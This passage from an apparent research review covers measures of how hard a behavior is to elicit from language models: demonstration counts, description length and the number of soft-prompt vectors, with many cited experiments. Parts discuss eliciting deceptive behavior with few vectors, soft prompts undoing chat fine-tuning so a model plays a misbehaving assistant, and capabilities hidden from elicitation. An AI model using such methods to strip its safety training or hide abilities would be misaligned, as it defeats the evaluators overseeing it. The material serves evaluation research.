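The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which tokens the automaton uses. Each arrow then needs bits for its starting state, final state and token. An automaton with 4 states, 8 arrows and 4 of the 16 possible tokens takes about 59 bits to describe. Doubling the states and arrows raises this to about 139 bits.

The team trained a transformer to predict text generated by automata that it had to infer from the context. They added a layer that compresses the network's hidden states (the intermediate values it computes) and predicts each compressed state from the earlier ones. The part of each state that the layer fails to predict estimates how much new information the network stores at that token, and the team used this measure instead of counting examples.

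Complex automata also produce less predictable text, so the team controlled for ordinary prediction loss. With this control, the correlation between stored information and code length was 0.37 across 1,000 new automata, which accounts for about 14% of the remaining variation. Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model, showed a similar trend. Repeating a random sequence also raises the measure because the model has to store the sequence to copy it, which the team acknowledges is a flaw.

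### Other rules and newer models

The relation with complexity also appears for rules about objects, but with many exceptions. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tested models on 112 rules from an earlier experiment with people. Each model labeled about 75 objects and saw the correct labels after each small group. On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 was right 98.7% of the time for rules about an object's own features, such as "blue or small", and 73.7% of the time for rules that can compare an object with others, such as "same shape as a yellow object". People's accuracy fell less, from 93.2% to 79.2%. GPT-2, a far weaker model given shorter lists of objects, reached 70.9% on the comparison rules, so GPT-4 may have learned little about them.

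Rules of equal complexity could produce very different results. When the team asked GPT-4 to state its rule, it gave an exact equivalent of "circle or blue", but its version of "blue or small" matched only 70% of the labels it had seen.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two rules GPT-4 followed when both fitted the same examples. One rule copied the first bit of a string, and the other took the majority of three other bits. On new strings where the rules gave different answers, GPT-4 followed the first-bit rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. A Bayesian predictor behaves similarly, because a flexible family of rules spreads its probability over more possible datasets and gives less to each one.

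This preference for simplicity depends on training. Deora's team trained small transformers on some sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous one and others in which it depended on the previous three. Given a sequence of the simpler kind, these models used the simpler statistics. Models trained only on the more complex kind did not, even though those statistics would have been enough.

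In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) altered arithmetic with nine rules, such as negating every result or exchanging two digits. They asked models, including GPT-5, to infer each rule from solved examples, and varied the number of examples. Models got about 20% of answers right without any examples, because the altered and ordinary answers are sometimes the same.

| Model | No examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
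|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.2% |

With a threshold of 70%, eight examples are enough for GPT-5 on average, while 512 are not for the other two models. Yet when the prompt stated the rule, GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with no examples. The same behavior can therefore be simple for a model when measured by prompt length but complex when measured by number of demonstrations.

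### Familiar rules and logically simple rules

A model may need few examples of a complicated rule if it met the rule often in training. Suppose a prompt labels years "yes" or "no", and by default the model guesses each label with probability one half. A rule that predicts every label with certainty then gains one bit of evidence per demonstration. With invented priors, two rules compare as follows:

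| Rule | Logical operations | Prior | Demonstrations to reach about even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap years: divisible by 4, and either not by 100 or by 400 | 6 | 1 in 16 | 4 |
| Years that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 | 1 | 1 in 65,536 | 16 |

The leap-year rule has the longer formula but needs a quarter as many demonstrations, because the model already learned the rule in training and the demonstrations only have to identify it.

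Herrmann's team observed a similar contrast. When they trained a network repeatedly on a small, fixed set of automata, it stored little new information while reading text from them, but much more for unfamiliar automata. One would expect it to store little if it only had to recognize which automaton the text came from, whatever that automaton's code length.

Familiarity with the ordinary answer can also make a simple rule harder to learn from examples. In O'Brien's experiment, Qwen2.5-72B still often gave the ordinary answer after 512 examples of exchanging two digits, a rule that takes one sentence to describe. It did much better when the rule was to add a constant or negate the result.

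In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the plurals of invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. Catalan and Spanish had almost equal scores for grammatical complexity, but the models, excluding the much weaker BERT, did significantly worse in Catalan than in Spanish. The number of speakers, which the team used as a stand-in for the amount of training text, predicted accuracy better than complexity did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study covered only four languages and its complexity scores were for the whole grammar rather than the plural rule.

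### What else changes the count

Identifying a concept can take far fewer well-chosen examples than random ones. "Divisible by 4" gives the same answer as the leap-year rule in all but three of every 400 years. A teacher can separate the two rules with one example, 1900, which was not a leap year, while someone drawing years at random would need about 133 on average to find one where the rules disagree.

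Examples that logically give the same information may not work equally well. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) showed GPT-5-nano one number and asked which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides it. Each number was divisible by exactly one of the five, so any of them was enough to identify the answer. When they used numbers whose divisibility the model had rarely got wrong in separate tests, its error rate was often zero and always below 10%. With other numbers, the error rate was often above 50% and sometimes 100%. The model ran with minimal reasoning, and stronger models made almost no such mistakes.

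Examples also teach the format of an answer. In O'Brien's experiment, the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, gave unreadable answers 64.0% of the time without examples and 22.4% of the time with 32. Its rate of ordinary arithmetic answers was also highest with 32 examples, so the examples had made its answers readable without teaching it the new rules. Models can also succeed by retrieving similar cases from the context instead of inferring a rule, and *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) raises this possibility about its text games.

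The ranking of concepts depends on the formal language. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) discuss the 65,536 possible yes-or-no rules over four yes-or-no features. In a language with nine logical operators, no rule needs more than eight symbols. Some rules need 16 symbols if the only operator is "not both", and some need 35 if the only operators are "or" and "not". "Circle or blue, but not both", a rule that GPT-4 failed to recover in Loo's experiment, is shorter in a language with an operator for "exactly one" than in a language without it. For concepts this small, the constant in the invariance theorem can be larger than the differences in length.

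Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose ease of learning as a more basic measure. They argue that largely the same meanings are easier to learn for neural networks of different designs, and that ease of learning explains which meanings human languages favor better than formula length does. Their evidence comes from networks trained on the concepts, so it could provide a separate ranking to compare with the number of demonstrations a pretrained model needs. If the two rankings matched, that would show that concepts easy to learn in training are also easy to learn from a prompt, but not that either kind of ease measures description length.

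## The number of soft-prompt vectors needed

Prompt length can also be counted in soft-prompt vectors, rather than tokens or demonstrations. To apply Nordby's measure, one trains a prompt of one vector, then prompts of four, sixteen and so on, and records the smallest length that brings out the behavior. The training method predates the measure and was meant to adapt one large model efficiently to many tasks.

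### Training the vectors

Lester and colleagues call their training method prompt tuning. Suppose the task is to label film reviews. With the vectors in front of one review, the frozen model gives the correct label, "positive", a probability of 0.2. The loss is the label's surprisal, −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The optimizer works backwards through all the model's layers, without changing their weights, and slightly adjusts every number in the vectors to make "positive" more probable. It then moves on to other reviews.

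Lester's team tried three kinds of starting values for the vectors, which were random numbers, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the task's labels. The label embeddings worked best for small models, but the choice made no difference for the largest model.

### Prefix tuning

A soft-prompt vector is part of the network's input, and the frozen layers compute all later activations at its position. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) instead trained the activations at the added positions in every layer. In the medium-sized GPT-2, which has 24 layers, one prefix position has 49,152 trainable numbers, compared with 1,024 for a soft-prompt vector.

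Li and Liang compared the two methods on turning tables of restaurant data into sentences. They scored the sentences by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references on a scale from 0 to 100. The full prefix scored 69.7. Vectors at the input alone scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty, so adding more vectors did not make up for the missing access to the upper layers.

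The best prefix length also depended on the task. It was about 10 positions for the tables and about 200 for summarizing news articles. Prefixes longer than the best length fitted the training data better but did slightly worse on new examples, which Li and Liang attribute to overfitting.

Nordby leaves prefix tuning out of the measure because it sets the model's internal state directly, so a trained prefix might produce a behavior that no input could produce.

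### Larger models and shorter prompts

Lester's team trained soft prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors for five sizes of T5, on the eight English language-understanding tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark. Most sizes needed more than one vector to do well, and going beyond 20 brought only small gains. The largest model performed strongly with just one vector, and the team suggests that larger models need less signal to produce a given behavior. With 100 vectors, the largest model matched the results of fine-tuning all its weights.

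The number of vectors needed also depended on how the model had been pretrained. T5's original pretraining taught it to fill gaps in a text with outputs that always began with a special marker. Prompt tuning often failed to override this, and on many tasks the mid-sized models never learned to output a valid label and scored zero. After another 100,000 steps of training on ordinary next-token prediction, about a tenth of the length of the original pretraining, prompt tuning worked reliably at every size. A behavior can therefore be hard to elicit with a prompt because the model was trained to answer in a different form, even if it has the relevant knowledge.

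### Conditional distance and conditional saturation

Lester's team varied the length to find a cheap setting. Nordby reinterpreted the same quantity as a measure of information. Training pushes each vector to affect the model's output on the task as much as it can, so the number of vectors that are still needed should reflect how much conditioning the behavior requires. Let L(M, D, n) be the loss of model M on a task with input distribution D after n vectors have had their training. The conditional distance for a loss threshold T is

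C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

Many tasks have no natural threshold. For these, Nordby uses conditional saturation, the length at which one more vector no longer lowers the loss by more than a small amount ε:

S(M, D) = min { n : L(M, D, n) − L(M, D, n + 1) ≤ ε }

(Nordby's paper prints the two losses in the opposite order. Read literally, that version would call a length saturated whenever one more vector helped.)

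Nordby's concern, in a 2024 post, is that a capable model with no goals of its own might still be easy to nudge by accident into acting deceptively. Deception is unlikely to arise by chance if it takes many vectors to specify, but a model that needs only one or two is fragile. To track this risk, Nordby planned to measure how many vectors it takes to produce harmless stand-ins for deceptive behavior as models grew stronger.

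### Experiments with Pythia and TinyLlama

Nordby ran the experiments on a single graphics card, using Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. The tasks ranged from repeating a string indefinitely to predicting chess games. The table gives the losses of the 410-million-weight model for each number of vectors:

| Task | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
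| Repeat a five-token string | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.0236 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Find a path across a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Skip eight tokens ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Continue text like that in pretraining | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

A loss of 0.158 means that the model gives each correct token a probability of about 85%, so a single vector is nearly enough for the one-token string. With one vector for the nine-token string, "the great and terrible meowster jones", the model wrote fragments of the phrase in scrambled order, and with 64 it repeated the phrase correctly. A single vector was less effective in smaller models. On the one-token string, the 70-million-weight model only reached a loss of 1.81 with one vector.

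The last row is a control. Pretraining had already optimized the model for exactly this task, so no prompt should improve its performance much, and none did. Nordby points out that an unexplained improvement here would be alarming in a powerful model, because it could mean the model normally predicts worse than it can.

In the pathfinding task, the model received a small grid with a start, a goal and some obstacles, and had to write out the moves from start to goal. The 160- and 410-million-weight models did better with 16 vectors than with 64. Nordby thinks 64 vectors are too few to overfit this task, and suspects that training stopped too early, since the loss was still falling in most runs with the larger models.

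Chess took by far the most vectors. Nordby tested only the two smaller models, on games from the website Lichess:

| Vectors | 70 million weights | 160 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 1.01 | 0.944 |
| 512 | 0.994 | 0.922 |
| 1,024 | 0.995 | 0.910 |

The smaller model stopped improving at about 512 vectors. Even with the best of these prompts, the models struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that the models probably have no significant ability at chess, and that the vectors use parts of unrelated mechanisms to get surface features right, such as move notation.

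In the chess and pathfinding experiments, Nordby trained a small network to compute each vector from facts about the example, such as the players' ratings, instead of training the vector directly. One vector could therefore vary from game to game, so it was also not quite the same unit as a vector in the other experiments.

In the last experiment, Nordby tried to undo fine-tuning with soft prompts. TinyLlama is an open model with 1.1 billion weights, and its chat version is slightly worse than the original at predicting ordinary web text. Nordby trained soft prompts for both versions on the same web text, because the original could also gain from adapting to a new collection of text. Without prompts, the losses were 2.3342 for the chat version and 2.3097 for the original. With 64 vectors each, they were 2.2935 and 2.2848, so the gap shrank by nearly two-thirds. The prompted chat model still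 slipped into dialogue more often than the original, probably because the web text contained few dialogues that could have trained this out. It was also much more likely to play a misbehaving assistant than it was without the prompt. Nordby takes the result as support for the view that fine-tuning is often shallow enough for an input to reverse it.

### How far the counts can be trusted

Conditional saturation compares n vectors with n + 1, but the tested lengths were 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, so we can calculate only the average gain per vector between them. For the smaller chess model, this average is 0.02 between 4 and 16 vectors, 0.004 between 16 and 64, and 0.00006 between 256 and 512. If the gains decline smoothly, saturation occurs at about 15 vectors when ε is 0.01 and at about 300 when ε is 0.0001. Nordby got roughly 512 by looking for the point where the curve goes flat, which amounts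 to setting ε close to zero.

Saturation is also defined as the first point where adding a vector brings little or no improvement. One vector raised the chat model's loss from 2.3342 to 2.3535, so the formula would put saturation at zero vectors, even though four vectors lowered the loss to 2.3071.

Short training makes both measures less reliable. Nordby trained each prompt for between 512 and 4,096 steps, compared with 30,000 for Lester's team, and most tasks did not converge. The five-token string should be easier to specify than the nine-token string, yet with 16 vectors its loss was more than twice as high, which Nordby attributes to unstable training. There is reason to think 16 vectors can do much better. The embeddings of a text prompt are themselves a soft prompt, and three copies of the string fit into 16 tokens. Given those copies, a model that can continue a repeated pattern would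 probably keep producing the string.

Even when training is incomplete, a measured conditional distance is an upper bound on the true one, because a prompt that reaches the threshold shows that its length is sufficient. A saturation estimate can be wrong in either direction. If the longer prompts were undertrained, the curve flattens early and the estimate is too low. If the shorter prompts were undertrained, later gains look larger than they are and the estimate is too high.

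Nordby's safety argument requires a lower bound on the number of vectors. If a behavior needed at least 64 vectors, no text prompt shorter than 64 tokens could elicit it, because that prompt's embeddings would be a working soft prompt with fewer than 64 vectors. But training can only show that 64 vectors are enough, and a reassuringly high count may reflect a poor optimizer that missed a shorter soft prompt.

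Even accurate saturation points would not measure how well a model does a task. The 410-million-weight model gains little beyond 16 vectors on both pathfinding and skipping ahead, but its loss on skipping ahead levels off at about 7.1, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in 1,200. Guessing at random among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Nordby saw no sign that the model had learned to skip, and suggests that the prompt may just have pushed it toward common words. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text eight tokens ahead with much certainty.

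The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. To reach a loss of 1.0 at chess, the smaller model needs between 256 and 512 vectors and the larger one between 64 and 256, so chess is closer to the larger model by conditional distance. But chess is farther from the larger model by saturation, because that model was still improving slightly at 1,024 vectors. A saturation count is hard to interpret without the loss at which it occurred, and seeing the whole curve is better still.

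Nordby lists four limitations. The right training settings vary with the task and prompt length, but the experiments used one learning rate throughout. Very long prompts work only if the model can attend accurately to all their vectors. Longer prompts also take longer to train, so stopping training early can give misleading results. Finally, differences between datasets can be mistaken for differences in ability, as would have happened in the TinyLlama experiment without its control.

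A more ambitious claim is that a capability is hard to hide from this method. Nordby argues that a model's workings must be transparent to gradient descent because gradient descent built it. This is plausible but not conclusive, because pretraining adjusted all the weights over an enormous dataset, and a short run that adjusts a few input vectors may still get stuck. The 2024 post says that a failed attempt does not guarantee the capability is absent, and that a strong attempt would need more tuning and many prompts trained from different starting points. It suggests testing the claim by fine-tuning a model to resist soft prompts and seeing whether any fine-tuning can block them without destroying useful abilities. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) notes that soft prompts work for a new task only if it is not too different from those in pretraining.

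### Vectors trained to imitate an expert

Current models allow a harder test than repeated strings. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or programming. They froze the earlier model, the student, and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors on correct answers from the later model, the teacher. In 22 of 23 settings, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. In one case, it raised the share of real software problems the student solved from 24.90% to 45.65%, slightly above the teacher's 44.05%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks it reports.

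The team also varied the length for one mathematics expert, based on the open model GPT-OSS-20B:

| Vectors | Share of the teacher's gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51.2% |
| 8 | 74.1% |
| 32 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 93.1% |
| 512 | 87.8% |

In Nordby's terms, the conditional distance is at most two vectors for half of the gain and at most 32 for nine-tenths of it. The decline at 512 vectors is another case of a longer prompt doing worse. Zhang's team warns against treating these lengths as amounts of information, because each vector contains thousands of continuous values (2,880 for this model).

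To find out what such a prompt had learned, the team tested a 256-vector prompt for the same expert on 100 mathematics questions that were not in its training data. They ran the student, the teacher and the prompted student on the same written solutions and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. The soft prompt reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. It made words such as "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely. Like the teacher, the prompted student questioned a result before moving on, whereas the student had tended to state the result and continue.

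The team then put written instructions in the same place. An instruction to question and check each intermediate result before moving on closed 2.1% of the gap. A longer version, which also asked for a second method and attention to edge cases, closed 1.6%. A neutral request to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%, and raising the model's reasoning-effort setting closed none of it.

The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Zhang and colleagues' claim that the prompt had learned a way of reasoning that cannot be put into words. They compared 256 optimized vectors with a few sentences of instructions, which they wrote by hand without searching for better ones. A text about as long as the soft prompt, containing worked solutions in the teacher's style, might have done much better. The test also measured how closely the student matched the teacher's choice of words, not how many problems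 it solved. Still, the difference is large, and it shows that the length of an obvious instruction can be a very poor guide to the number of vectors a behavior takes, and vice versa.

### Putting soft prompts into words

If a few vectors elicit a harmful behavior, an evaluator will want to know what they mean and whether a user could type something equivalent. The simplest way to interpret a vector is to find the token whose embedding is nearest to it. Lester's team found that the nearest tokens to a vector were often related to one another, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". For prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which were on nature and science, many of the nearest tokens were words like "science" and "engineering". But the nearest tokens for a whole prompt, read in order, did not form instructions.

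Later work gives reasons not to interpret soft-prompt vectors by their nearest words at all. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports that soft prompts can solve a task while their nearest words spell out an arbitrary text, even the definition of a contradictory task. These prompts performed within 2% of the best soft prompt of the same length, and they were easier to find for larger models. *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey et al., 2023) found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language.

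The word nearest to a trained vector may also just be the token it started from. In the six models Zhang's team examined, between 84% and 100% of the vectors were still nearest to their starting token after training. The vectors in five of the models had nevertheless moved far from that token, while those in the sixth, GPT-OSS, had hardly changed direction. Before training, the same vectors closed only 2% of the gap to the teacher, so a list of nearest words doesn't show what produced the other 85 percentage points.

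Replacing the vectors with those words usually destroys the effect. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that it loses all the performance gain. They also searched for effective prompts made of ordinary tokens, but these were hardly more readable. With the five-word prompt "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", a small model classified film reviews with 81% accuracy. When the search also rewarded probable text, accuracy fell to 71% and the prompt still had nothing to do with films.

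Asking the model to explain its own soft prompt works better if the vectors appear in a suitable context. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes prompts of four vectors, trained to make a small Gemma model behave as if it had read a known instruction. A prompt for "Be concise" closed 97% of the gap to the instructed model, but its nearest words included "London" and a Korean verb, and the model's descriptions of it were muddled. A prompt trained inside frames such as "Be ___" and "You should ___" closed 99% of the gap, and the model described it as "Be concise."

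Framing the vectors closed less of the gap for a behavior with no obvious wording, a brooding literary style that the experimenter had produced by steering the model's activations. Vectors inside a frame closed 66% of the gap, compared with 76% for vectors in front of the message. The model's descriptions of the framed vectors included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and references to characters who do not exist.

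*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a similar result for soft prompts trained on simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of unrelated scripts. When a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training, it often described the task exactly.

One can also train a model to translate soft prompts into text. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained 20-vector prompts for thousands of tasks, then trained a copy of the same model to translate the vectors into a description of the task. For tasks of sorting sentences into five categories, the translations named 80% of the right categories on average. When used as prompts, the translations kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance. The length of each translation is therefore an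 upper bound on the length of the shortest text prompt for the behavior, but usually at a much lower level of performance than the vectors achieve.

### Later uses of vector counts

Most later studies that vary the number of vectors do so to choose a setting, as Lester's team did. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) tests soft prompts transferred from one model to another, comparing lengths from 5 to 200 vectors on four classification tasks. On IMDb film reviews, the score rose from 75.95 with 5 vectors to 83.65 with 100, then fell to 79.92 with 200. On tweets, it dipped between 20 and 50 vectors before rising again, so a rule that stops adding vectors when the score first levels off would have stopped too soon.

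Evaluators also use soft prompts without counting their vectors. Erkan, writing for the company Aleph Alpha, recommends briefly training a short soft prompt before testing a model that has had only pretraining. Such a model may have learned an answer but fail to give it in the format the test expects, and the prompt is meant to fix this. The method separates a lack of knowledge from an unfamiliar form of answer, the two sources of distance that Lester's team had encountered with T5 and that conditional distance adds together.

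The measure most similar to Nordby's counts the vectors needed to reproduce a given text exactly. According to *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), the length of text that a frozen model can be made to reproduce grows in proportion to the number of vectors, and the length per vector is greater for passages from books than for random tokens.

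## What soft-prompt vectors can store and what they cannot change

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained single soft-prompt vectors that made frozen models reproduce long passages, including lists of random words. Nordby regards a behavior that takes one vector as trivially accessible, which suggests that it comes naturally to the model. That conclusion is unsafe because one vector can also elicit arbitrary text.

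### Long texts from a single vector

Kuratov's team used Lester's prompt tuning with one text as the only training example. They trained a separate vector for each text, for up to 5,000 steps from random starting values. They counted a text as reproduced if the model's top prediction was right for more than 99% of the tokens, given the vector and the correct preceding tokens.

Some texts came from old books, which the models may have seen in training, and others from fan fiction published after the models' release. A third group was words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. In the table, information gain is how much the vector lowers a text's total surprisal, the same quantity as Pass's value of a prompt.

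| Model | Longest book passage (tokens) | Information gain, books | Longest random text (tokens) | Information gain, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 396 | 65 | 501 |
| Pythia-410M | 96 | 431 | 72 | 630 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 793 | 139 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 3,292 | 460 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

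The results for fan fiction were almost the same as for books, so the vectors did not depend on passages that the models had memorized. One vector is enough to make Llama-3.1-8B produce a list of several hundred random words, which is not natural to any model, so we cannot conclude from the number of vectors alone that an output is natural.

The table also suggests that some of Nordby's counts were well above the minimum. In Nordby's work, a single vector failed to make a 410-million-weight Pythia model reliably repeat a nine-token string, while in Kuratov's, a single vector made a Pythia model of the same size reproduce 96 tokens of prose. The tasks differ slightly, since Nordby's model had to keep repeating the string, but better training would probably have reduced Nordby's count to one.

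Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Sixteen vectors made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens, 14 times the limit for one vector. The team estimates by extrapolation that 128 vectors could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce all of *The Hobbit*.

### Theoretical capacity and actual use

A vector of d numbers, each stored in b bits, can take at most 2^(d·b) different values. If each value leads to one text, the vector can select among at most that many texts. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^L texts of L tokens, so one vector can cover all of them only if

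L ≤ d · b / log₂ V

For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096, b is 16 and V is 128,256, which gives a limit of about 3,860 tokens. Predictable text could exceed this limit because it carries fewer than log₂ V bits per token. To measure how much of the capacity a model uses, Kuratov and colleagues counted the additional tokens it predicted correctly because of the vector. On book passages, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 1,094 more tokens correctly, or 28% of the limit. Llama-3.2-1B used 22% of its capacity, and Pythia-1.4B, whose vectors are the same length as Llama-3.2-1B's, used about 8%. The team suggests that better pretraining allows a model to use more of its capacity.

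A soft-prompt vector that reproduces 1,568 tokens of ordinary text takes up 65,536 bits, slightly more storage than the text does, so it isn't a compact description of it. The input becomes 1,568 times shorter only because a vector is a much larger unit than a token.

How much text a model could reproduce depended on the text's surprisal rather than its length. For Llama-3.1-8B, the longest random text was half as long as the longest book passage, but the information gains differed by only 7%. Each model could perfectly reproduce texts whose total surprisal was below a threshold specific to that model. For texts above it, the vector removed a roughly constant amount of surprisal. This is consistent with the vector having to supply only what the model cannot predict. The Pythia models fit the pattern less well, since their gains were 26% to 46% higher for random texts than for books.

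Kuratov's team defines information gain in bits, but the published numbers may be in nats, the natural-logarithm unit that training software normally reports. One nat is 1.44 bits. The book passages suggest bits, because a gain of 4,866 bits over 1,568 tokens is 3.1 bits per token, a normal surprisal for prose, while the same number of nats would be 4.5 bits per token, which is rather high for this model. The random texts suggest nats. A word drawn from a list of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, so 4,541 bits would cover at most 273 words, and a text of 792 tokens would need 2.9 tokens per word. If the gain is in nats, the figure is 2.0, which is more plausible for Llama's large vocabulary. Neither check is decisive, because the gains are averages. The unit doesn't affect comparisons between models or texts, and the gain for books is only 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits if the numbers are in bits,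 or 11% if they are in nats.

### Perfect recall and damaged ability

Reproducing one string is much narrower than showing a behavior across many inputs. Kuratov's test was also lenient, because it supplied the correct preceding tokens at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors with 99% accuracy on this test could fail almost completely when the model had to generate the text by itself. In one set of runs with Llama models, less than 1% of the generated tokens were correct. The few errors on Kuratov's test were nearly always in the first two tokens, and during generation one wrong token at the start made the rest of the text diverge from the target.

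Tarasov's team therefore built up each text one token at a time. They trained a vector until the model produced the first token, then used that vector as the starting point for the first two tokens, and so on. They stopped when a fixed number of training steps was no longer enough for a perfect reproduction. For Llama-3.1-8B, this method reached an average of 1,438 tokens, all correct in free generation. Vectors trained on 1,568 tokens at once reproduced only 40% of them correctly. The lenient test therefore does not explain the large capacity of a single vector.

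The optimization method still made a big difference. When the team computed each vector from 256 trainable coordinates instead of adjusting its numbers directly, the average rose to 1,697 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and from 335 to 957 for SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model. Measured capacities are therefore lower bounds. They also depend on the frozen network. After the team cut Qwen3-8B down to its first layer and retrained it briefly, one vector could hold 119 tokens. The capacity was 625 tokens with eight of the model's 36 layers and 774 with all of them. The same number of vectors can therefore hold different amounts of text in different models.

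Tarasov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test what else such a vector does to a model. The questions came from HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. For each question, they trained a vector to reproduce the question's text and placed it in front of that text. The vector added no information, so accuracy would have stayed the same if the vector were harmless.

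| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |

The damage was worse when the models had to write their answers. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, accuracy fell almost to zero because the output no longer contained a valid answer. A random vector in the same place did little harm, so the training caused the damage, not the unfamiliar input itself.

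The team then blocked the vector's influence on Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag but left the model unable to reproduce the text. The late layers gave the vector the most attention, but blocking it there changed little. The vector evidently works by disrupting the early processing that the model's other abilities depend on.

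These experiments show that a vector can elicit a text while damaging the model's other abilities. This may not be true of every powerful vector, since the training did not reward these vectors for preserving other abilities. A soft prompt for a behavior, however, is trained on many inputs, and damaging the model's answers to those inputs would raise the training loss.

### One vector in place of a system prompt

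A system prompt is a better test case than a single string because it has to work for any question a user asks. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained one vector to stand in for each prompt. They call this vector a behavior-equivalent token, although it is a free vector and not a vocabulary token.

The team first trained one helper vector for each model, which made the model repeat whatever text came before it. For each system prompt, they then trained a second vector with two aims. Followed by the helper, it had to make the model write out the system prompt. On its own, it had to make the model answer users' questions as it would with the full prompt. For this second aim, the model answered each question with the full prompt in place, and the team trained the vector to reproduce the resulting next-token probabilities.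 They gave this aim nine times the weight of the first. After training, they discarded the helper.

One set of prompts, averaging 337 tokens, described characters for the model to play. The score was how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer by GPT-4. The other prompt had 1,584 tokens of worked examples for GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Pass also used, and the score was accuracy.

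| Input before the question | Llama-3.1-8B, role-play | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B, role-play | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 73.7 | 38.8 | 70.0 |
| Full system prompt | 69.3 | 82.0 | 94.5 | 82.4 |
| One vector trained only to reproduce the prompt | 21.4 | 2.5 | 52.2 | 64.2 |
| One vector from ordinary prompt tuning | 46.7 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 78.3 |
| 16 vectors from ordinary prompt tuning | 28.5 | 73.6 | 40.2 | 79.8 |
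| One behavior-equivalent token | 66.2 | 81.7 | 92.9 | 83.2 |

Across four models, the behavior-equivalent tokens reached 98.9% of the full prompts' scores on average. This figure overstates how much of the prompts' effect the tokens reproduced, because the models already score fairly well without any prompt. For role-play, the single vector recovered 97% of the improvement due to the system prompt on Qwen3-4B but only 65% on Llama-3.1-8B.

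The vector trained only to reproduce the prompt did much worse, and on Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than using no vector. A vector can therefore store every word of an instruction, in the sense that the model can reproduce the text from it, without making the model follow the instruction. When given the instruction as text, a model normally follows it rather than repeating it.

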